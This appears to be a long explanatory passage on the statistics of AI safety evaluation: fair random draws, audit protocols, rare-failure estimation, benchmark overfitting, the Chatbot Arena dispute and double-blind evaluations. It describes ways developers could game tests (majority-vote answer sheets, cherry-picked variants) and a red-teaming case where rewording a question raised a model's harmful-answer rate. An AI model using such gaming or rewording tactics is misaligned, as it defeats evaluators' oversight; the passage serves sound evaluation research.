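Combining sources works because one good source is enough. Let *R* be a uniformly random string of *n* bits and *X* a string from any other source, and combine them bit by bit, as in the two-party coin toss. For any *X*, exactly one value of *R* gives each possible result, so every result has probability 2⁻ⁿ. This needs no assumption about anyone's computing power.

Combining sources that are only partly random also makes the result more random. If two independent coins each land heads 55% of the time, they differ 49.5% of the time, so the bias falls from five percentage points to half a point.

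The condition is that *X* must not depend on *R*. A dishonest source that reports last can break this condition and choose the seed. If someone has drand's signing key, the guarantee for a seed made from a NIST pulse and a later drand value depends on NIST. A corrupt NIST insider who also had the key could work out the coming drand value and pick a pulse to suit it.

Public dice are a useful third source, since no mathematical discovery would help anyone predict them. The evaluator could roll them in front of witnesses, record the digits, and add beacon values that appear a few minutes later. Thirty-nine rolls of a ten-sided die give slightly more than 128 bits of randomness, and 78 rolls give more than 256. The witnesses have to trust the dice, but someone who loaded them would also have to predict or control the beacons to fix the result.

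A small draw doesn't even need a pseudorandom generator. Choosing 100 prompts from 1,000 takes about 464 random bits, and one NIST pulse has 512. The evaluator can number all the possible samples, divide the pulse by the number of samples and use the remainder to pick one. The bias is less than one part in 100 trillion. Eight throws of the 20 dice that Texas officials used would also provide enough randomness. The evaluator would still need a hash function for the commitment, or a custodian whom both sides trust to hold the pool.

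### Averages without a hard problem

Larger samples need more random bits, but an auditor who only wants an average can manage with very few. Suppose the pool has *p* prompts, where *p* is a prime number slightly above a million. (An auditor can pad the pool with a few blanks to get a prime.) The auditor picks two random numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1, and the *i*-th draw is the prompt at position

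(*a* × *i* + *b*) mod *p*.

For any two draws and any two positions, exactly one choice of *a* and *b* sends those draws to those positions. Every pair of draws is therefore as random as two independent draws, a property called pairwise independence. The sample as a whole is far from random, because anyone who knows two positions can work out *a* and *b* and then all the other positions. But this method needs only 40 random bits, while 25,000 independent draws would need about half a million.

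Pairwise independence is enough for an average because the variance of a sum depends only on pairs. If the auditor marks each answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the average of *m* draws has a variance of at most 1/(4*m*), just as with independent draws. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error using only the variance, then gives

Pr[error ≥ *ε*] ≤ 1/(4*mε*²).

For 25,000 draws and an error of two percentage points, the bound is 2.5%. It holds against a developer with unlimited computing power, provided that *a* and *b* are truly random and that nobody changes the model or the pool after learning them.

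Fully independent draws allow a much stronger bound. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of the same error at no more than

2*e*^(−2*mε*²) = 2*e*⁻²⁰,

or about 4 in a billion. A secure generator would achieve nearly the same figure from a short seed, but only if its hardness assumption holds. Looked at the other way, about 5,500 independent draws are enough for a 2.5% bound, so an auditor who wants to avoid the assumption has to test between four and five times as many prompts. Repeating the whole procedure with three separate pairs of random numbers and taking the middle result reduces the chance of failure from 2.5% to less than 0.2%.

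Couteau and colleagues use pairwise-independent draws to save the auditor work. The auditor sends the developer a short description of the sample, the developer runs the model on all of it and reports the answers, and the auditor rechecks a few of them. A developer who wanted to shift the average by two points would have to falsify at least 500 of the 25,000 answers. An auditor who then reran 200 randomly chosen prompts would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one false answer.

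The method is much less useful for finding rare flaws. If 50 prompts in a pool of about 1,000 are bad, an ordinary random draw of 100 has less than a 1 in 200 chance of missing them all. For pairwise-independent draws, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that this chance is below about 1 in 5, and an evaluator who knows the formula could place the bad prompts to make a miss more likely. An inspection for rare flaws should therefore use a fully random draw or a cryptographic generator.

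## What a random sample of prompts can show about a model

After a fair draw, an evaluator runs the model on the drawn prompts and uses the number of failures to infer something about the prompts that weren't drawn. Even with a fair draw, there are statistical limits to what they can infer. The usual formulas and the generator's guarantee both assume that the developer finished the model before the draw.

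### Averages and clean samples

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the error shows how far the failure rate in a random sample is likely to be from the rate in the whole pool. For *m* prompts, the difference is less than

√(ln 40 / (2*m*)) ≈ 1.36 / √*m*

at least 95% of the time. That comes to 14 percentage points for 100 prompts, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 12,000, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The formula does not depend on the size of the pool. A thousand prompts measure the average over a billion prompts as precisely as the average over 50,000.

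A sample with no failures supports a stronger claim. If the model fails on a share *p* of the pool, the chance that it passes on all *m* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For *p* = 0.1% and *m* = 3,000, that is about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/*m*. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 2.2%, because it must also hold for failure rates near 50%.

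These figures barely change if the evaluator draws the prompts with a secure pseudorandom generator. If no feasible test can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness with an advantage above one in a trillion, a 5% chance of a misleadingly clean sample becomes at most 5.0000000001%. An evaluator who wants a more reliable result will therefore gain more from adding prompts than from improving the randomness.

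### A clean test and a billion queries a day

A failure rate below 0.1% can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate. Language models in public use answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures a day, and a rate of one in a million means 1,000.

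A model that fails once in a million queries would pass a test of 3,000 random prompts 99.7% of the time, so passing barely distinguishes it from a model that never fails. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate with 95% confidence would require about three million prompts without a failure and a judge that almost never mislabels an answer.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if it is sent again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share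 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An automated judge labelled these answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but some of the rarest "harmful answers" may still be the judge's mistakes.

An evaluator who samples one answer to each randomly drawn prompt gets an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, because both the prompt and the answer are chosen at random. The estimate doesn't show whether the model fails every time on a few prompts or occasionally on many. This difference matters if an attacker can repeat the same prompt thousands of times, since a prompt that fails only occasionally is then likely to fail at least once.

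### Letting the developer do most of the work

Large samples are expensive, especially if people have to read the answers. The developer can afford them more easily than an outside auditor can, but has a reason to lie about the results. Computer scientists study this kind of problem as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalising, in 2021, the question of whether someone could check the result of a learning algorithm using far fewer resources than running the algorithm would take.

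Couteau and colleagues ask the same question about evaluating a finished model. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of it, and reject it if the true rate is more than three points away. The gap between acceptable and unacceptable error, *g*, is then 0.02. The auditor may accept or reject the claim if the error falls inside the gap.

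To measure a rate to within *g*, the developer evaluates about 1/*g*² prompts. The auditor can recheck far fewer. To shift the reported rate by *g*, the developer would have to falsify at least a fraction *g* of the answers, so rechecking about 1/*g* answers chosen at random will probably find a false one. For *g* = 0.02, the developer evaluates on the order of 2,500 prompts and the auditor rechecks on the order of 50.

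These figures leave out large constants. By the formula Couteau and colleagues use for independent samples, keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below 10% takes about 74,000 prompts. After allowing for sampling error, a false claim that looks plausible must include false answers to at least 0.5% of the prompts, or about 370. An auditor who rechecks 600 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, and still does less than a hundredth of the work.

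Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better, since the auditor needs on the order of 1/*g* checks and the two parties together need on the order of 1/*g*². They also prove that an honest developer must accept some risk of failing. An auditor who never rejected a true claim could reject only answers that would be impossible if the claim were true, and a small sample of answers is almost never impossible, even when it is unlikely.

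### When the two sides label answers differently

The auditor may think an answer is harmful when the developer honestly thinks it is not. Couteau and colleagues handle this by allowing a certain number of mismatches. If the two sides disagree on a share *κ* of the prompts, the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2*κ*. Disagreement on 0.5% of prompts would reduce a gap of 0.02 to 0.01 and make the audit about four times as much work for both sides. If they disagree on more than 1%, no protocol can work, however many prompts they evaluate, because the auditor's labels would be compatible with both an acceptable and an unacceptable error in the developer's claim.

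This seems a serious limitation for safety testing, since two people judging borderline answers could easily disagree on more than one in a hundred. A wider gap would help, but it would make the certificate vaguer. Even a successful audit only certifies the rate according to the developer's labels, so the two sides need to agree on detailed labelling rules before the draw.

### Prompts from real users and prompts from a generator

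An auditor would ideally test the model on what people really ask it. Couteau and colleagues show that the developer can then save the auditor some labelling, but the auditor has to collect on the order of 1/*g*² fresh prompts whatever the developer does.

The proof considers two populations of users whose failure rates differ by 2*g*, with the developer's claim true in one and false in the other. A dishonest developer in the second population can send exactly the messages that an honest developer would send in the first. The messages therefore contain no information about which population is real, and the auditor must rely on the collected prompts alone. This is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, which takes about 1/*g*² tosses. The bound applies to rates well away from 0% and 100%. Near zero, the rule of three applies instead, and about 3/*g* prompts are enough.

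Auditors who share one collection of real prompts all have to trust whoever gathered it. A randomness beacon doesn't solve this problem, because a fair draw from a developer's usage logs doesn't show that the logs are complete.

The auditor's job is much easier if a public program generates each prompt from a random string, for example by filling in templates. Both sides can then recreate any prompt from its string, so the auditor needs to run the program only about 1/*g* times, once for each answer to recheck, and never has to collect or send the full sample.

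### One audit set for many auditors

Generating the prompts also lets many auditors share one set. In the procedure Couteau and colleagues describe, the parties first fix the model, the prompt-writing program, the labelling rules and the method for deriving random strings. A later public value, such as a lottery result or a beacon output, determines the strings and therefore the prompts. The developer runs the model on all of them once, and any number of auditors can then each check the results with about 1/*g* evaluations.

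The same set of prompts can support several measurements, such as the rate of harmful answers, the rate of useful ones and the difference between two groups of users. The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements. In the example with *g* = 0.02, going from one measurement to a hundred raises the number of prompts from about 74,000 to 166,000. The developer can reuse the model's answers, though each new labelling rule may need new human judgements. All hundred measurements have to be fixed before the public value appears, or someone could choose the ones for which the sample happens to make the model look good.

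When auditors share a set of prompts, their errors are no longer independent. If chance produces an unrepresentative set, every auditor who uses it will reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement will add no evidence.

Auditors must choose which answers to recheck using randomness that the developer cannot know before sending the answers. If they reused the beacon value that selected the prompts, the developer could work out the 600 positions in advance, answer honestly there and lie about the other 73,400. The auditors can use private coin flips, or they can have the developer commit to all the answers and then use a later beacon value to select the checks, so that outsiders can see that the choice was fair.

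Couteau and colleagues also have a protocol in which the developer never sends the full list of answers, and there the order of events matters at every step:

1. The developer sends the total number of harmful answers.
2. The developer splits the sample into two halves and sends a total for each. The auditor checks that the two add up.
3. The auditor picks one half at random, and the developer splits it again.
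4. After about 17 splits, for 74,000 prompts, a single prompt is left. The auditor runs the model on it and compares the result with the developer's claim.

If the original total is wrong by 2% of the sample, each run of this procedure has at least a 2% chance of exposing the lie, so the auditor repeats it many times. But a developer who knew which half would be checked could avoid detection by always putting the whole error in the other half.

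The certificate covers only the model, program and labelling rules that the parties fixed at the start. An update to any of them requires a new audit. The guarantee does not cover a model that its owner secretly changes after seeing the set.

### From generated prompts to real use

A certificate for generated prompts applies to real use only to the extent that the generated prompts resemble real ones. Couteau and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, *τ*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of prompts. The model's failure rates on the two sources can differ by at most *τ*. If an audit finds that the failure rate on generated prompts is within one percentage point of 3%, and *τ* is 0.05, the rate in real use could be as high as 9%.

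The bound is much weaker for small groups. If one group of users accounts for 10% of the generated prompts and *τ* is only 0.01, the failure rate for that group could still differ by up to 22 percentage points between generated and real prompts.

The audit does not measure *τ*, which may well be large. If a program can tell generated prompts from real ones with an advantage of 0.3, then *τ* is at least 0.3. The bound is a worst case, since the two sources could differ in ways unrelated to the failure in question. But to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate this way, an auditor would need a *τ* below one in a million, which is hard to imagine for anything that imitates human users.

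### Red-teaming looks for the worst case

A random sample of prompts measures a model's average behavior over a pool that somebody wrote. Red-teamers usually want to find the worst thing a model will do, so they change a prompt until it works and then build on what they learned. If they drew prompts at random, they would waste most of their effort on ones they already expect to fail.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They had another model rewrite the question in 25 ways, without asking it to make the question more effective. The worst version raised the chance to 19%. A random sample from a pool that contained only the original question would not reveal this.

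The average also depends on who wrote the pool. Padding the pool can hide bad prompts from an inspection, and it can also lower the failure rate. Doubling the pool with prompts that every model refuses would halve the rate. The average also gives every prompt equal weight, but attackers share the prompt that works. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.1%, but it fails every time for anyone who knows that prompt.

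Searching for failures has the opposite weakness, because finding one does not show how common it is. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off. It cites OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it gets in use, but the estimate becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare.

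The two approaches can be combined to some extent. An auditor could treat an automated red-teaming program as the source of prompts and certify how often its attacks succeed. That rate would help compare two models, but it would not show how well either would withstand a better attack.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

The rule of three treats every answer as a pass or a fail, which throws away information, because some prompts that pass come much closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues use that information to forecast failures. For each prompt they estimate *p*, the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output. They then look at how the highest *p* grows with the number of prompts *n*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests a straight line when they plot

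−log(−log *p*)

against log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it.

When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, it underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the same scores. The researchers tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from 3,000 prompts to a billion queries would span five and a half. They also assumed that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so a forecast is of little use for predicting what attackers who adapt will find.

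Most of these forecasts used the probability of one specified sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

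Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model give that answer. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for comparable estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

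In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version instead, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small model, their estimates for events rarer than one in ten million used 128 samples each and, on average, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. They tested the method on artificial events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, whose true probabilities they could check independently. Whether it works as well for real harms in large models is an open question.

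Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers. It starts from random prompts, keeps the worst fraction, generates variations on those, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and half of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the starting prompts are strings of tokens picked with the help of another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

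All these methods use random numbers, so a developer could run them several times and report the lowest estimate. Importance sampling looks especially vulnerable to this. If the unsafe model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will give one that is far too high. Taking the random seed from a beacon would prevent this, as long as the developer had committed to the unsafe model and the judge beforehand.

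### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

For most safety benchmarks, the average is still the main result. Ghosh and colleagues make a tenth of AILuminate's practice prompts public and keep the official ones hidden. With 12,000 prompts in each set, even a small gap between the two scores is suspicious. If a model gives harmful answers to about 3% of both sets, chance alone would rarely make the two rates differ by more than 0.45 percentage points. A model that scored 3% on the practice prompts and 4% on the hidden ones would almost certainly have been fitted to the practice set.

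That inference holds only if the split is random. MLCommons could prove that it is, without revealing any hidden prompts, by publishing salted hashes of the whole pool and then using a beacon value to divide it.

The comparison cannot detect a model that has learned both sets equally well. MLCommons therefore keeps more prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the test to check for overfitting.

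## How a held-out set wears out with use

The statistical guarantees for a random sample weaken once the developer uses the score to decide how to build the next model. Statisticians call this adaptivity, and it can spoil a held-out set even if the draw was fair and no items leaked.

Testing many models is not a problem in itself. If the developer finished *k* models before the draw of *n* items, Hoeffding's inequality gives

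Pr[some score is off by more than *ε*] ≤ 2*k e*^(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 1,000 items, a single model's score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true value at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the scores of 100 models are all within 6.4 points, and those of a million models are all within 9.4. These bounds don't apply when a model depends on earlier scores on the same items, because the model is then no longer independent of the items.

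### A good score from random answers

Suppose a test has *n* yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports exact scores. A developer who knows nothing about the subject submits *k* answer sheets filled in by coin flips. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and makes a final sheet by taking a majority vote on each question.

A random sheet's score differs from 50% by 1/√(2π*n*) on average, or 1.26 points for 1,000 questions. After the reversals, the sheets therefore average 51.26%. With 100 sheets, each question gets about 51.26 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 5, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. In general, the expected score of the final sheet is

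Φ(√(2*k* / (π*n*))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With 1,000 sheets instead of 100, the score rises to 79%. The developer has still learned nothing about the subject, and would get 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. This version would yield about 57% from the same 100 scores. They simulated it on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final sheet scored well above chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

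Keeping the questions secret does not prevent the attack. A model can choose each answer by applying a keyed hash to the question's text, so each new key produces a new set of effectively random answers. The developer can build a model that answers by majority vote of 100 such hashes without seeing any of the questions.

If the developer learns about the held-out sample only through scores, a sample drawn with a secure pseudorandom generator wears out just as fast as a truly random one, so better randomness wouldn't help.

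Developers who are trying to build a good model overfit the held-out set much less than this. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on the website Kaggle in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored on 3,600 test items. They found little overfitting, and the leaderboard's errors were mostly within the range expected from chance. One explanation they offer is that people learn little from each score if they check only whether it clearly beats their previous best.

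### Rationing the scores

An evaluator can limit how many scores the developer gets. When the number of scores, *k*, is much smaller than the number of questions, *n*, the attack adds about √(*k*/*n*)/π to the score. Keeping that below one percentage point takes about 1,000 questions for every score reported. A set of 12,000 yes-or-no questions, as many as there are prompts in AILuminate's official set, would therefore support about 12 exact scores.

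The evaluator can also make each result less informative. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that after a developer has received *b* bits of results, the chance of a misleading score is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a model fixed beforehand, because the developer has seen one of at most 2ᵇ possible histories. If the evaluator wants scores accurate to within five points, about 139 extra items offset each bit. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals one bit, while a score rounded to a tenth of a percentage point reveals about ten. Ten verdicts therefore require about 1,400 extra items, and ten such scores require about 14,000.

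Fine rounding of scores gives almost no protection. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt's attack works even if the rounding step is as large as 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. It rounds each new score to a multiple of that margin. Random answer sheets reveal very little under this rule, because each new record makes the next one harder to set. Among 100 random sheets, only about five would beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin were required.

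The possible error grows like √(*k*/*n*) with exact scores, but no faster than roughly (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) with the Ladder. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.26. Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a margin. It compares each new submission with the previous best one, item by item, and requires an improvement larger than the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. When they replayed the Kaggle competition with this rule, the rankings hardly changed.

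A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is also better suited to competitions than to safety certificates, because if a developer's newest model were much worse than the one before, the leaderboard would still show the old score.

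### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for analysts who have a training set they can study freely and a held-out set they can consult only through the algorithm. In AILuminate's case, the practice prompts could play the part of the training set. The procedure would then be:

1. The evaluator chooses a threshold *T*, such as one percentage point, a noise level *σ*, and a budget *B*. They add random noise of average size 2*σ* to *T*.
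2. For each model the developer submits, the evaluator computes the average score on the practice set and on the held-out set.
3. The evaluator adds fresh noise, of average size 4*σ*, to the noisy threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, the developer receives only the practice average, which they could have computed themselves.
5. If they do, the developer receives the held-out average plus noise of average size *σ*. The budget falls by one, and the evaluator draws new noise for the threshold.
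6. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With this noise, replacing any one held-out item would barely change the probability of any response, a property called differential privacy. Developers therefore learn almost nothing about individual items and can't fit a model to them, however cleverly they choose the next submission.

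The number of models the evaluator can check this way grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, *n*, as long as the practice average is badly wrong for fewer than about *n*² of them. But with the theorem's constants, checking 1,000 models to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, takes about 70 million items. If the developer had fixed all 1,000 models beforehand, about 2,100 items would be enough. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible and illustrate the method on synthetic data. An evaluator with a few thousand prompts could still use the method, but without the formal guarantee.

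The noise has to stay secret, because a developer who knew it could subtract it. So it can't come from a public beacon value alone. The evaluator could generate it from a secret seed, publish a commitment to the seed at the start, and reveal the seed after retiring the test. Anyone could then check that the evaluator had not adjusted the noise to favour one developer.

### The limit on reuse

Thresholdout limits what it reveals about the held-out set by using it only when the practice set is misleading. A more ambitious mechanism would accurately answer any question of the form "what share of the population has this property?", however the analyst chose it. Reporting exact averages fails after roughly *n* questions, as the random answer sheets show. Earlier work by Dwork and colleagues gave an efficient method that stays accurate for about *n*² questions.

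*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient mechanism with *n* samples can accurately answer more than about *n*³ adaptively chosen questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered the limit to about *n*², so the known method is close to the best possible.

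In the proofs, an analyst invents a population in which every item contains its own secret key. The mechanism holds *n* of these items, and the analyst knows the population but not which *n* were drawn. For each question, the analyst assigns a 0 or a 1 to every item and encrypts each value with that item's key. The mechanism can therefore read only the values for the items it holds, so its answers have to depend on those values.

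The analyst chooses the values with a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing pirated films by giving each customer a slightly different copy. Over many questions, the answers match the values of the held items more often than they would by chance, so the analyst can identify those items one by one and drop them from later questions. After about *n*² questions, the analyst has identified nearly all of them and can ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative and the mechanism gives a wrong answer.

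The encryption needs only a one-way function, and Håstad and colleagues showed that one-way functions exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. An evaluator who trusts a generator to draw the sample must therefore accept this limit on reusing the sample. Some limit would remain even if one-way functions did not exist, because Steinke and Ullman prove a similar result, without any assumption about computing power, for data with on the order of *n*² features.

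For 1,000 items, *n*² is a million questions, ignoring constants, and no real developer tests a million models or designs the population of test items around secret keys. The theorems rule out a general method for reusing a test set indefinitely, but they don't imply that ordinary use will wear one out quickly. The Ladder avoids their limits by tracking only the best score instead of answering every question.

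### Fresh draws from a larger pool

An evaluator with more items than one test needs can draw a new sample for each model. The developer publishes a hash of the finished model, and a later beacon value selects the items, so the developer can't have learned from earlier scores which items would be selected.

Suppose the pool has 24,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer uses the majority-vote attack with 100 random answer sheets. The table shows how much this adds to the score of the final sheet:

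| Items used for each score | Points gained |
|---|---|
| The same 1,000 every time | 10 |
| All 24,000 every time | 2 |
| A fresh 1,000 every time | 0.4 |

Fresh draws work best because an answer sheet that did well on one sample was mostly lucky on those questions, and few of them appear in the next sample. They also make comparisons noisier, because two equally good models would face different questions, and each score has a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. Writing new items for each test would remove the remaining gain, but it would cost much more.

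The person who writes the items can adapt too. In NoCherry's per-item mode, an evaluator registers prompts one at a time and soon sees which ones the beacon has selected for opening. They could word each new prompt so that it falls alphabetically between the opened prompts and the hidden ones. If the beacon selects it, the next prompt goes after it, and if not, before it. Every opened prompt would then come alphabetically before every hidden one, even though each selection was perfectly random.

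Omri Ben-Eliezer and Eylon Yogev studied this kind of attack in 2020. They proved that a random sample still represents the whole stream if it is large enough for the number of properties that people will check. For *R* yes-or-no properties fixed in advance, a sample on the order of

(ln *R* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

keeps every measured share within *ε* of the truth, except with probability *δ*. Alphabetical order defeats the sample because "comes before this word" is a separate property for every possible word. In 2021, Noga Alon and colleagues replaced ln *R* with a more precise measure, the Littlestone dimension, which can be small even when the number of properties is infinite. An inspector who only wants to know what share of the prompts is faulty is checking a single property, so the evaluator gains almost nothing by adapting.

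### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users every day, so its test set hardly wears out. The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* is mostly about selecting which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants, then asked how much a developer gains by publishing only the best score.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance easily explains the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but the paper's summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants.

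LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice about how widely the variants' scores vary. LMArena estimates that 50 variants with 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. The company's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that some variants really are better than others, and that helping developers find the best one is part of a benchmark's job.

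LMArena's estimate of the luck involved looks about right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the gain from this kind of selection at about 10 points for a model with 3,464 votes, the median at launch. If a single AI judge with one fixed set-up replaced the human voters, the gain would be about 41 points, because more votes would not average out that judge's quirks.

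The estimate answers only part of the complaint. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the site's first reply didn't address the withheld scores, which would help people see how well companies are building useful models. Private variants also give companies more data. Singh and colleagues found that running three variants instead of one raised their share of the site's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. LMArena disputes how much such data helps, arguing that their training experiment is weak evidence about the live site because it was tested on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge.

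Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants before a release, but Arena now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Waiting for new votes is a good remedy for lucky selection, because users cast them after the developer has chosen a variant. It does not remove the advantage of extra training data, and Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

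Most benchmarks have no way to collect new votes, but researchers can correct their scores for luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resample the test items to estimate how much chance inflates the score at each rank, then adjust the scores accordingly. Their method assumes a fixed set of models, so it doesn't cover a developer who builds the next model in response to the last score.

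### Prompts on the developer's servers

Evaluators can also expose a test set simply by running it. Companies usually keep their best models on their own servers, so an evaluator has to send them every prompt. Truong and colleagues point out that each call lets the company log the prompt and, deliberately or not, train on it later. A human examinee would remember and pass on much less. Fresh draws make this problem worse, because after 100 draws of 1,000 prompts from a pool of 24,000, the company's servers would have received about 99% of the pool.

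This has probably happened on a large scale. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Simone Balloccu and colleagues, which found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The leaks covered about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey shows that OpenAI received the items under terms that did not rule out training on them, but it does not show that OpenAI did so.

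TRUCE, a system from Microsoft Research India, lets a developer and an evaluator run a test without trusting each other with the model or the prompts. It can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Alternatively, it can use secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange encrypted messages and learn only the final result.

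The enclave adds far less overhead than multi-party computation. For the language model Llama2-7B, it increased the time per test item by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per item and needed about 199 terabytes of communication for 5,153 items. Multi-party computation doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but the fast version assumes that both sides follow the protocol and know the model's architecture.

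Rajore and colleagues also deal with an evaluator who shows inspectors a good set of prompts and then tests models on a different one. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the set, and the enclave checks the prompts against that commitment before running the test. This would tie the scores that people read to the prompts examined in an inspection like NoCherry's.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

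In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software for both trials.

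The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on AILuminate prompts from MLCommons' reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the general procedure:

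1. One side starts an enclave on a rented cloud computer. The only special power this gives them is the ability to switch it off.
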